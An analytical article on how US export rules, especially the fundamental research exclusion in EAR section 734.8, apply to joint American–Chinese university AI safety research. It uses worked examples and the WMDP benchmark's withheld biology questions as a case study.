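# The US fundamental research exclusion and joint US–Chinese university work on AI safety

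## What US export controls cover and what they exclude

The United States controls the export of civilian goods, software and technology that may also have military uses. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Section 734.8 of the EAR excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Universities call this the fundamental research exclusion. It usually allows an American professor to discuss unpublished findings with a colleague from Beijing without asking the government first.

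AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. It produces papers, code, test sets that measure what a model can or will do, and sometimes model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. When an American and a Chinese university collaborate on this research, such material regularly crosses the border, and the EAR treat some of it as exported even when the researchers share it in the same room in the United States.

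### What the rules reach

Part 734 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, defines what is "subject to the EAR". This includes every item located in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. Foreign-made items are also included if they contain more than a set share of controlled US content (for China, generally 25 percent of the value) or are made with specified US technology or equipment.

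The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of official questions and answers, treats even wholly foreign technology as subject to the EAR for as long as it is on an American server. If a Chinese laboratory uploads its own unpublished code to a partner's machine in Illinois, that copy therefore becomes subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies.

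"Items" means goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information for developing, producing or using something, a narrower meaning than the everyday one. Information outside that definition is not subject to the EAR, and BIS gives a product's basic function or purpose as an example of such information. Two scholars comparing American and Chinese proposals for regulating AI companies are unlikely to exchange any technology in this sense.

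The Commerce Control List names the items that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers sensitive. Each entry has a code with a category number and a letter: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology. Entry 3A090, for instance, covers certain advanced chips. Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list are labeled EAR99. BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* gives a rule of thumb that information is likely EAR99 if it does not help anyone reproduce a listed item or improve its design. General machine-learning methods have no entry of their own, so most code from an AI safety laboratory would probably also be EAR99, if the EAR apply to it at all.

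Whether exporting an item subject to the EAR requires a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. For transfers of technology to foreign nationals, *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds the recipient's nationality and institutional affiliation. An EAR99 test script can normally go to an ordinary Chinese university without a license. The same script may need one if the university is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. The exclusion therefore matters most when the partner is listed, because it takes the script out of the EAR regardless of who receives it.

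The EAR do not regulate collaboration itself. As BIS explained, they control the transfer of items and generally do not control services. However, Part 734 also covers certain activities of US persons that relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or some military-intelligence users. These limits depend on what a person does, so they apply even if all the information a researcher exchanged was excluded.

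### Exports that stay in the country

Under the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, including by email or upload. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A doctoral student from Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals, such as refugees, are not foreign persons, so sharing technology with them is not a deemed export. The deemed export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

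Technology or source code is released through an oral or written exchange, or when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals it. A glance at a machine is not necessarily enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule rather than the questions and answers of the same title, explains that a release occurs only when the technology is actually revealed, not when access merely becomes possible. For example, a Chinese student with a password to a repository has received nothing until she opens it.

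Export controls therefore apply to routine work in university laboratories. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a guide for its staff, lists research collaborations, travel with research equipment, international shipments and software transfers among the activities that may be covered. Without an exclusion, a professor would have to classify each piece of unpublished technology and check the nationality of everyone in the group before a weekly meeting.

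### From a Cold War directive to section 734.8

The idea that open science should stay outside these controls came out of a debate in the early 1980s, when American officials feared that Eastern Bloc intelligence services were collecting military technology from universities. In 1982 Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem, sponsored by the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. His panel concluded that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little of it.

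The Reagan administration drew on that finding in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the 1985 *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Its policy was that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required control over federally funded work at universities and laboratories, agencies were to use classification, and to decide on it before awarding the grant. The directive defined fundamental research as basic or applied scientific and engineering work that researchers normally publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production.

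The last sentence of NSDD-189 barred restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole for control. The worry has some basis in the text, since export control rests on statute. NSDD-189 is also a presidential instruction to federal agencies about research they fund, so a university that wants protection from the EAR must rely on the provisions of the EAR itself.

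US export control regulations have excluded fundamental research for at least a quarter of a century. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from an association of research universities, reproduces a provision under which research at a university "normally will be considered fundamental research". By then the exclusion was also broader than NSDD-189 in that it did not depend on federal funding.

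For years the EAR applied different rules to research depending on where it was done. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) had one set of rules for universities, another for federal laboratories and a third for companies. "University" meant an accredited institution in the United States. Research based anywhere else fell under the rules for companies, so a Chinese university in a joint project was treated like a private firm. If researchers acquired knowledge in the United States and applied it abroad, that also counted as an export of the knowledge, so work in a colleague's laboratory in China could be an export.

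BIS replaced this arrangement with today's section 734.8 in a rule of June 3, 2016, which took effect on September 1 of that year. The new rule dropped the sorting by institution and the separate mention of basic and applied research. BIS explained that the core of the concept was that researchers publish and share the work without restriction, and that more definitions would not change the outcome. An earlier draft used the term "non-proprietary" research. Twenty commenters objected, most of them because they found the word vague, and BIS replaced it with the current phrase about restrictions that researchers have accepted. BIS also added mathematics at the suggestion of one of its technical advisory committees.

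The most important change for AI was the addition of software. The draft exclusion covered only "technology", but BIS added "software" throughout the section after thirty-two commenters objected. Some of them pointed out that researchers may write up findings in a computer language as well as a natural one. Without the change, a joint safety project could have shared its paper more easily than its code. Two commenters asked BIS to treat physical goods the same way, but it refused, saying that the policy reasons for the exclusion apply only to technology and software.

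BIS says the new definition has the same scope as the one in NSDD-189, and told universities they need not revise compliance manuals that use the older wording. In March 2026, Mayer Brown described NSDD-189 as still current but noted growing pressure in Washington to narrow the protection for research involving China.

That pressure had not changed the text of section 734.8 by the summer of 2026. The version BIS posted, dated January 6, 2025, under the heading *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, matches the official text of August 17, 2026, and both give June 2016 as the date of the last amendment. BIS has since amended the EAR, including Part 734, through an interim final rule on advanced chips and remote computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to the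 law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its official summary mentions no change to the exclusion, but does announce the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 measure that had put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list and that the Commerce Department never enforced.

### The test

Section 734.8 excludes technology or software only if it arises during or results from fundamental research and is "intended to be published". Under paragraph (c), research is fundamental if it is in science, engineering or mathematics, its results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly" among researchers, and the researchers have "not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". Paragraph (b) explains when results count as intended for publication.

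AI safety research seldom falls outside the definition of fundamental research because of its subject matter. Computer science and statistics are plainly within it. A study of AI policy might not be, but its findings would rarely count as "technology" under the export controls anyway.

It can be hard to tell whether such results are ordinarily published, because "ordinarily" may refer either to what people in the field publish or to the practice of the particular team. BIS has given support to both readings. Its officials wrote that fundamental research is identified by its type, "and particularly the intent and freedom to publish it", and that in principle the institution does not matter. For most university work on AI safety, the two readings give the same answer. They could give different answers if an academic team reproduced something that companies usually keep secret, such as the training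 methods behind a leading commercial model. Based on the official guidance, I think a team with complete freedom to publish would have the stronger case, though the regulation does not settle the question.

The exclusion also depends on what the researchers have agreed to. A contract that lets a company keep results as trade secrets is a proprietary restriction, and a promise to let an agency block publication is a national security restriction. The effect of limits on who may join the team is less clear, because the regulation mentions them only as an example of controls that the government may impose on work it funds. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, takes a stricter position in its guidance to staff, which says that a project loses the exclusion if it accepts citizenship-based limits on its membership.

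Paragraph (c) covers only restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Paragraph (b) is broader, since it requires that researchers be free to publish "without restriction". Suppose a team studies how people respond to a manipulative chatbot and promises the participants that it will never release the transcripts. Under the wording of paragraph (c), the research is still fundamental, because privacy is neither a proprietary nor a national security reason. But the transcripts are not intended for publication, so section 734.8 does not cover them. This matters only if the transcripts contain technology, and they probably don't.

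Results count as intended for publication "to the extent" that the researchers may publish them, so the exclusion can cover only part of a project's output. If a team publishes its paper but decides to keep the code proprietary, the EAR covers only the code. According to BIS, a later decision to withhold material does not turn past exchanges into violations, though it may create a license requirement for future ones. Results that were restricted qualify once the restriction expires. Certain narrow reviews by a sponsor, to protect patents or the sponsor's own secrets, do not disqualify results. Slow publication does not disqualify them either, since BIS deleted the words "or delay" from its draft after a commenter observed that papers are often late for reasons unrelated to their content.

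Research can qualify before it is published, and even if it never is. An older answer in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* counts research intended for publication as fundamental whether or not a journal accepts it. Because the exclusion covers what "arises during" the research, it applies to unfinished code and conversations about failed experiments as well as the final manuscript.

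BIS has applied the fundamental research exclusion to exchanges with Chinese scientists. In one of its questions and answers, a professor wanted to tell a visiting Chinese scientist about unpublished results in engineered ceramics. BIS answered that the professor needed no license if the research was done at the university, the professor intended to publish it and no contractual controls applied. The answer was the same if the conversation took place in China. The professor could also work in the Chinese scientist's laboratory, provided that whatever the professor released there was published or came from fundamental research. BIS added, as a caution without legal force, that the professor should probably assume someone would later debrief the Chinese scientist about anything of military value.

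### What goes into a project and what comes out

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not everything researchers use to produce them. Under the first note to section 734.8, it does not apply to technology or software already subject to the EAR that is released for use in fundamental research. If a company gives a university design files on condition that they stay confidential, those files remain controlled even if the resulting paper will be public.

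The exclusion does not cover physical objects. BIS illustrates this with a joint British and American university project on the Marburg virus. The partners may discuss methods and findings without a license, and foreign nationals may work in the American laboratory, but sending samples of the virus to Britain requires a license. BIS gives the same answer about an American university that wants to send a controlled pathogen to a foreign partner. In AI research, the same limit applies to hardware. An American team can tell its Chinese partner exactly how it ran an experiment on a server full of advanced chips, if the account is meant for publication, but the exclusion does not let it ship the server.

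Research projects often start from the output of earlier ones, and the drafting history helps clarify how the exclusion treats such inputs. BIS first proposed a note saying that the exclusion did not cover inputs "except to the extent" that they came from earlier fundamental research. Six commenters objected that this arbitrarily narrowed the conduct of fundamental research under NSDD-189. In the final rule, BIS replaced it with the present, shorter note, explaining that both were meant to say that information nobody intends to publish is not fundamental research. The present note applies only to inputs that are "subject to the EAR". A test set that one university produced in open research last year, and is about to publish, is not subject to the EAR, so a second project can use it without losing the exclusion.

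Inputs can also qualify for exclusion under section 734.7, which treats information as published when someone submits it to researchers conducting fundamental research and intends it to become public if accepted for publication. BIS added this provision in 2016 to accompany the note. A company can use it to give a university a dataset for eventual release, but not a dataset it wants to keep confidential.

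### Information that is already public

Section 734.7 is separate from the fundamental research exclusion, and a project can rely on either. It excludes unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, whether in a library, at an open conference, or on a public website. The material does not have to come from research, so a company's engineering manual qualifies once the company posts it for anyone to read.

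The two exclusions differ mainly in when they take effect. Fundamental research is excluded from the start if the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so, whereas the publication exclusion applies once material becomes public, regardless of its history. Some commenters in 2015 found the publication exclusion too generous, and one called internet posting a "loophole" because a site may be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for material to stay up. BIS kept the provision and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR.

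Section 734.7 also treats a manuscript, dataset or algorithm as published once an author submits it to a journal, to the organizers of an open conference, or to domestic or foreign co-authors, intending it to become public if accepted. This provision alone therefore allows an American to send such a draft to a co-author in Nanjing. A conference is open if all technically qualified people are eligible to attend and may take notes. Organizers may charge a reasonable fee and select attendees by scientific competence, but the conference is not open if they forbid notes altogether. AI safety workshops sometimes have confidentiality rules, which are worth checking before relying on section 734.7 to cover what is said there.

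Encryption software is the main exception, because publishing it does not always exempt it from the EAR. The same is true of certain computer files for making firearms. The EAR also has exclusions for teaching in a university's catalog courses, for patents and for some work on technical standards, none of which require the research to be fundamental.

### No application and no certificate

Three legal positions can each allow a researcher to send a file to China. She may hold a license, which she or her university applied for and which BIS may have granted with conditions. She may use a license exception, a standing permission in the EAR that requires no application but has its own conditions. Or the file may not be subject to the EAR, in which case the EAR impose no obligations on sending it. Results covered by the fundamental research exclusion are in this third position, so the researcher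 has no form to file or license number to quote, and BIS will not normally know that she sent them.

Researchers and universities decide for themselves whether the exclusion applies, without government approval. At Louisiana Tech University, the research office goes through a checklist for each project and refers any that raise a possible problem to an export control officer, who advises the lead researcher on which rules apply. The university can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for advice, but the answer has limited value. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) as they stood in 2012, anyone unsure whether an item was subject to the regulations could request a determination. The current text omits that provision and states that BIS classifications and advisory opinions are not determinations that an item is "subject to the EAR" and that nobody may rely on them as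 such.

BIS presumes that research at an accredited institution of higher education in the United States is fundamental. However, the presumption does not hold if the facts do not meet section 734.8, and when BIS removed it from the regulation in 2016, the agency explained that it has no effect on the legal status of technology. The presumption also does not extend to the Chinese partner, although the partner's results can qualify under the same criteria.

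A team that wrongly treats restricted results as fundamental research and shares them abroad may have exported controlled technology without a license, which is subject to administrative and criminal penalties under the EAR. Breaking the terms of a federal contract can bring further sanctions under other laws.

A project that complies with the EAR must still comply with other rules. The State Department's arms regulations define fundamental research separately, and the University of Rochester's *U.S. Export Control laws* presents that definition alongside the EAR's. The Treasury Department administers sanctions separately. A grant may also forbid a collaboration that the EAR do not restrict, and Chinese law applies to the Chinese partner regardless of US rules.

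## A joint paper with an unlisted university

In 2023 a group led from Peking University posted *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, a long review of research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. For export control purposes, a survey written with American co-authors is about the simplest kind of joint paper. It draws mostly on papers that anyone can read, which section 734.7 already puts outside the EAR, and adds a way of organizing them and an assessment of each. Little of what it adds is "technology" as the EAR use the word, and any that is would count as a result of fundamental research, so long as no funder had a say over the text.

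In an experiment, the partners exchange more kinds of material. In the hypothetical example below, an American and a Chinese university together tune a language model to be helpful without being harmful, and plan to release their code, data and weights. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers people prefer. No sponsor attaches conditions, anyone in either group may take part, and everyone expects to publish.

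The example assumes that the Chinese university is on no US list. BIS can add names to the Entity List, so a team should check the list again before each new stage of a project. In July 2026, the Pentagon added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University to its separate Section 1286 list, extending it beyond institutions linked to the military, according to Frontado's *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (2026). The Section 1286 list affects federal grants and creates no export license requirement. A co-author who also works for a listed employer complicates the check, even if the university is not listed.

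The partner's status matters only for items the exclusion does not cover. Most such items from an AI safety project would be EAR99 and need no license to be shared with an unlisted university, so a team that wrongly assumes the exclusion applies will usually have broken no rule.

### From the first conversation to release

The project begins with a video call in which the American professor explains how her group measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Much of this is published or too general to be technology. Section 734.8 excludes the rest if it "arises during" fundamental research, but does not say when research starts. Planning an experiment is a normal part of doing one, so the natural reading includes the call. On a narrower reading, an idea the professor already had is an input to the research and did not arise during it. The narrower reading would seldom change the outcome,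 because an idea from her earlier open research is outside the EAR anyway. However, the new project does not exclude from the EAR a method she learned as a consultant under a confidentiality agreement.

The two universities may also sign a short memorandum promising to obey export control law. This promise should not affect the fundamental research exclusion. Under the text posted by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a "general reference" to export control laws is not a specific national security control. That provision concerns research funded by the US government, but it would be odd to treat the same promise more strictly in a project without government money.

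The team's shared notes, which record the settings tried, the scores obtained and the runs that failed, also arise during the research. Under paragraph (b) they count as intended for publication "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" them, so the team need not plan to publish every line. On that basis, the American can email the notes to Beijing and let a Chinese doctoral student in her own laboratory read them.

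Unfinished code qualifies under the same wording. The team should look more carefully at code that wasn't written for the project. A library that the American group wrote for an earlier open project raises no difficulty. A private tool that a student brings from a company internship is an input and stays subject to the EAR. It is probably EAR99, so export law would probably still let her send it to this partner, though the company may object on other grounds.

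The test data consist of prompts meant to draw harmful answers and people's ratings of the model's replies. A list of questions is rarely information for developing or producing anything, so much of the data may not be technology. Ratings used to train a model are more likely to qualify, since they help to develop software. The team doesn't have to settle this question if it is free to publish the data, because the exclusion then covers any part that is technology. If it decides that some prompts are too dangerous to release, the exclusion may not cover them, and the team would need to determine whether they are technology.

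It is unsettled whether the trained weights are software or technology. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS has since repealed, listed the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models as technology, under entry 4E091. The entry applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. A model with seven billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need about 4 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/2,000 of the threshold.

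Whether the tuned weights count as technology or software makes no difference for the joint project, because section 734.8 covers both and the weights result from the research. If the team is free to post them, the American researcher may send them to Beijing before they are public.

The weights the team started from are an input, and they count as published under section 734.7 if they came from a public website that puts no limit on passing them on. Some model licenses restrict redistribution, which makes that status less certain. The simplest solution is for each partner to download its own copy, so that the American partner sends nothing. Separate rules apply to the machines used for training.

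When the team has a draft, the American can also rely on section 734.7, because she is sending a co-author a manuscript intended for publication. Her university's patent office may ask to read it first, which paragraph (b)(1) allows if the only purpose is to protect patent rights and the delay is temporary.

A review on the Chinese side could cause more trouble, for example if the Chinese university's security office must approve every paper before submission. Paragraph (b) allows only patent reviews, sponsor reviews, and the internal systems of US federal agencies and federally funded research centers. A separate note covers voluntary review by the US government. A foreign university's security review fits none of these.

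Paragraph (c) does not specify whose national security counts, so an office that can stop a paper has arguably imposed a national security restriction. The review could also be read as an ordinary workplace rule, since it is a routine check of all the university's papers and computer scientists who always pass it remain free to publish. The first reading is closer to the text if the office really can refuse. The American group can limit the problem by getting written confirmation that it may publish its own results whatever the office decides. The words "to the extent" would then support treating the American results as excluded even if some of the Chinese ones are not.

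At release, the team posts the paper, code, data and weights on public websites. Section 734.7 covers whatever the team posts without limits on further distribution. Notes and earlier versions that stay private still depend on section 734.8.

### Rejected papers and results nobody writes up

If a conference rejects the paper, section 734.8 still applies because it doesn't require acceptance. The authors have a weaker case under section 734.7 until they submit the manuscript elsewhere or post it online.

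Rejection matters legally if it leads the team to change its plans. For example, the American university might decide to license the code to a start-up and stop sharing it. Under the second note to paragraph (a), that decision makes the code subject to the EAR. The next version the professor sends to Beijing then needs a classification, and the Chinese group's transfer of the American code to somebody else might in principle need one too.

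A side result that nobody writes up is harder to classify. Suppose the team notices that one way of weighting the ratings also makes the model better at mathematics, and the two groups discuss it by email but take it no further. Paragraph (a) requires that the result be "intended to be published", and in the ordinary sense of those words, this one was not. That reading has some support from BIS's remark that information nobody intends to publish is not fundamental research.

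The regulation, however, gives the phrase its own meaning. Paragraph (b) equates intent with freedom to publish, and the note about changes of plan refers to a decision to restrict results, not a loss of interest in them. On this reading, which fits the text better, the emails were outside the EAR when the researchers sent them and remain so. Their case would be much weaker if they had agreed at the outset to keep the mathematics finding to themselves. A team that wants to avoid the argument can put leftover results in an appendix or a public code repository, or at least record early that any member may publish any result.

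### How much joint work there is

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on joint American and Chinese safety papers. For each year, it reports how often AI safety papers with American authors also had co-authors in other countries. China overtook the United Kingdom as the Americans' most frequent partner in 2017 and was still ahead in the last year included. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

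Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends before most of the recent growth in the field. They also counted a paper once for each foreign country represented among its authors. A paper from Stanford, Tsinghua and Oxford therefore adds to both the Chinese and British totals, which don't measure how closely the Americans and the Chinese worked together.

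Their data come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which uses a machine learning model to identify safety papers under a deliberately broad definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research. American organizations had authors on 30 percent of them and Chinese organizations on 12 percent. ETO calls these figures estimates because the model sometimes picks out the wrong papers and the count omits articles published only in Chinese. That omission should matter less for joint papers, which are mostly in English.

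ETO data also show more than 46,000 joint US–Chinese papers on all AI topics in a decade, more than for any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). If 2 percent of those papers were on safety, the same share as in AI research generally, there would be about 900 joint safety papers. The true number is probably lower, since ETO found Chinese authors less common in safety than in other parts of AI.

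China ranks lower among American research partners in the narrower field of AI bias. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research in that field, found 13 joint American and Chinese papers, compared with 29 between the United States and Britain, 17 with Canada and 14 with Germany. China's first place in the broader data may therefore depend on which topics count as safety. The 13 papers were about 3 percent of the 389 with American authors, but more than a fifth of the 60 with Chinese authors.

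The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that the share written jointly by Chinese and American researchers had been declining, and that their partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told the magazine that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that colleagues worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. One professor's impression is weak evidence of how many collaborations exist, but it suggests that people avoid contacts that the EAR permit.

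In March 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference run by a foundation in San Diego, published a handbook that appeared to bar institutions on a broad US government database of restricted parties, along with their collaborators. The organizers withdrew the policy four days later and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. The China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count papers at the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' achievements. So a Chinese co-author at a university on no US list had a reason to avoid the conference, even though American export law had not changed.

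### Which safety topics rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues also asked which kinds of technical safety work carry the least risk when the partners' governments are rivals. They considered four risks of joint work: advancing potentially harmful AI capabilities everywhere, helping the rival catch up, revealing other sensitive information, and giving a partner an opening for sabotage or misuse. They then rated four areas in which people have proposed or begun cooperation.

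| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals sensitive information | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

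Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Bucknall and colleagues consider this fairly safe because the partners can agree in advance what to check and need not learn anything else. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly aircraft with limited-resolution sensors over one another's territory. The risk rises if the work requires details of existing chips or data centers, or if one side hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Developing the tools in public would make such a flaw easier to find.

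Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They score best because they mostly set down what both sides already know. They are also the least like a university research paper, as Bucknall and colleagues recognize, and more open to political pressure.

Evaluations are closer to what academics do, and their risk depends on the subject. A joint test for false or biased answers reveals little, but testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may require knowledge that neither government wants to share. Building a benchmark together is also safer than joint testing that gives the partner access to an unreleased model.

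The main objection to this is that safety techniques can make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues accept that the objection has force and give RLHF as an example. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to a military. Evaluation has a similar problem. To find out the most a model can do, researchers look for ways to get its best performance, and developers can adopt those methods. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. A difficult test can also give developers a target.

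Bucknall and colleagues answer this objection by choosing topics carefully. They would verify only what both sides know, and test for bias before testing for weapons. That is sensible, but it does little to answer the objection for the research that academics most often want to do. Training a model to behave better, as the team in the example does, is not among the four areas they rated. The ratings are also their own judgments, not measurements of what either country gained from past projects. They say they did not set out to identify the most suitable areas or investigate the specific benefits of each, so a topic with a higher risk could still be the better choice.

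Researchers could also choose topics on which the two governments agree. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found strong or moderate overlap on several concerns, including transparency to users and the reliability of systems. Overlap on privacy was weak. However, they were looking for subjects that diplomats could discuss, and shared concern about reliability does not make a particular technique for improving it safe to share. They also gathered the documents in April 2024, before the second Trump administration. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that the later renaming of "safety" institutions reflected a shift in focus from a risk the two countries share to an advantage each wants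 to keep.

Section 734.8 has no test for any of this. A joint paper that makes models both safer and more capable qualifies on the same terms as one about labeling AI-generated images. Part of the objection also applies to any open publication, since a Chinese laboratory can read an American paper whether or not a Chinese author helped write it. Bucknall and colleagues observe that the risk of advancing dangerous capabilities can be a reason not to do a piece of research even without collaborators. Co-authorship adds earlier access and the practical knowledge that is left out of the paper, such as which settings failed and why. The exclusion covers that knowledge too if the team is free to publish it.

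## Results held back because they are dangerous: the WMDP benchmark

AI safety researchers sometimes decide not to publish results, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards or a test question whose answer would help someone make a weapon. Withholding such material may be responsible, but the exclusion in section 734.8 then doesn't apply to it, because it covers only what researchers intend to publish.

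Under the second note to paragraph (a), in the version on the Bureau of Industry and Security website, technology or software becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep it "restricted or proprietary", if it is within the regulations' general scope. The note makes no exception for good motives, so a professor who withholds an attack because it is dangerous is in the same position as one who withholds it to sell it.

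A result that the team withholds loses the exclusion because nobody intends to publish it, but the paper, code and data that the team releases keep it. Under paragraph (c), research stops being fundamental if the researchers have "accepted" restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A team that decides for itself to withhold one result has not accepted a restriction from anybody, at least in the ordinary sense of the word.

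University guidance is not always clear on this. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* describes the results of fundamental research as excluded "regardless of whether or not they are published". That is right for a rejected paper, but it can't be right for a result the team has decided to keep secret, unless the second note has no effect. The University of California is closer to the text in telling its staff that whether the exclusion applies depends mainly on the actual and intended openness of the results.

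### A public test with a private remainder

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues released part of a dataset and kept the most dangerous part private. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests how much a language model knows that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biosecurity (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemical security (408). A model with a low score probably knows too little to help an attacker much. A high score is harder to interpret, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

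Two US organizations, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, led the project. Some contributors worked at universities in India, Japan and Israel, but the paper lists none from a Chinese university.

The benchmark also tests "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Li and colleagues tried their own method on Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Its score on the biology questions fell from 75.3 to 30.7 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.6 to 70.6 percent. The method also removed harmless knowledge of virology. In an experiment on another model, further training on cybersecurity texts restored the lost knowledge, so the method offers little protection once a developer has released the weights.

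To avoid giving attackers instructions, the team wrote questions about knowledge that leads to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. The team immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two additional experts checked every question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concern lay. Finally, with guidance from outside lawyers, the team assessed whether publication complied with the EAR and the State Department's arms regulations.

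The filtering left 122 sensitive biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to check whether the public questions were a good substitute. The model they tested, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This supports using the public biology questions as a proxy, but the check covered only one model and neither of the other subjects.

The team removed a different group of questions after release. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 4,157 questions at launch. According to the project's notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the team fixed formatting problems and dropped some cybersecurity questions in April 2024. Those questions had already been public, and the natural reading of section 734.7 is that taking a file down does not undo its publication.

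The released questions are not subject to the EAR in any country, and developers still use them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder, which answered 83.2 percent of the biology questions and 65.9 percent of the chemistry questions correctly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses all 408 chemistry questions.

The 122 private questions, by contrast, became subject to the EAR under the second note when the team decided to withhold them, to the extent that they contain technology that is not already public. That condition could matter a good deal because the team wrote biology questions from published papers, and a question that merely restates a published finding contains published information even if the question itself is secret. But the biology questions also test some practical know-how that papers often leave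 out, such as how to troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

Sharing weapons knowledge may well require a license even if the recipient is an unlisted Chinese university, because the Commerce Control List includes dangerous pathogens and toxins, and related technology can be controlled too. Most code from an AI safety laboratory is different in this respect. The stronger the safety case for withholding a biology question, the more likely sending it to China would require a license.

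### Withholding for good

Suppose the American and Chinese universities in the earlier example build a test like WMDP together and agree never to release the 40 most dangerous questions. After that decision, section 734.8 clearly does not cover those questions. The Americans may still discuss the published questions with their partner, but before sending any of the 40 to Beijing again, they need to work out whether that question contains technology and how the control list classifies it.

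This applies even to questions the Chinese group wrote. The copy on the American server is subject to the EAR, so sending it back to them could in principle require a license.

It is less clear what the partners may exchange before they decide whether to publish a question. Someone has to read the question to judge whether it is too dangerous, and in a joint team that person may be in Beijing. The exclusion should cover sharing a draft as long as the team is free to publish it and has not decided against doing so. The same argument would be hard to make for questions the team wrote for a private set, since it never intended to publish them. Each group could avoid the problem by screening its own questions and sharing only those that pass.

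The co-authors may also disagree about whether to publish. The note does not specify whose decision counts if the Americans want to keep a joint result secret but the Chinese group is free to publish it and plans to. The Americans could argue that the result is still intended to be published, but this would be a weak argument for sending the Chinese group details that only the Americans have and have decided to keep secret.

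A private question set can still be useful to both sides. The American group can run a publicly available Chinese model on the questions and send its partner only the score. The score is unlikely to be controlled technology, because a percentage contains no information about how to make a weapon. Li and colleagues published scores of this kind for their own private set.

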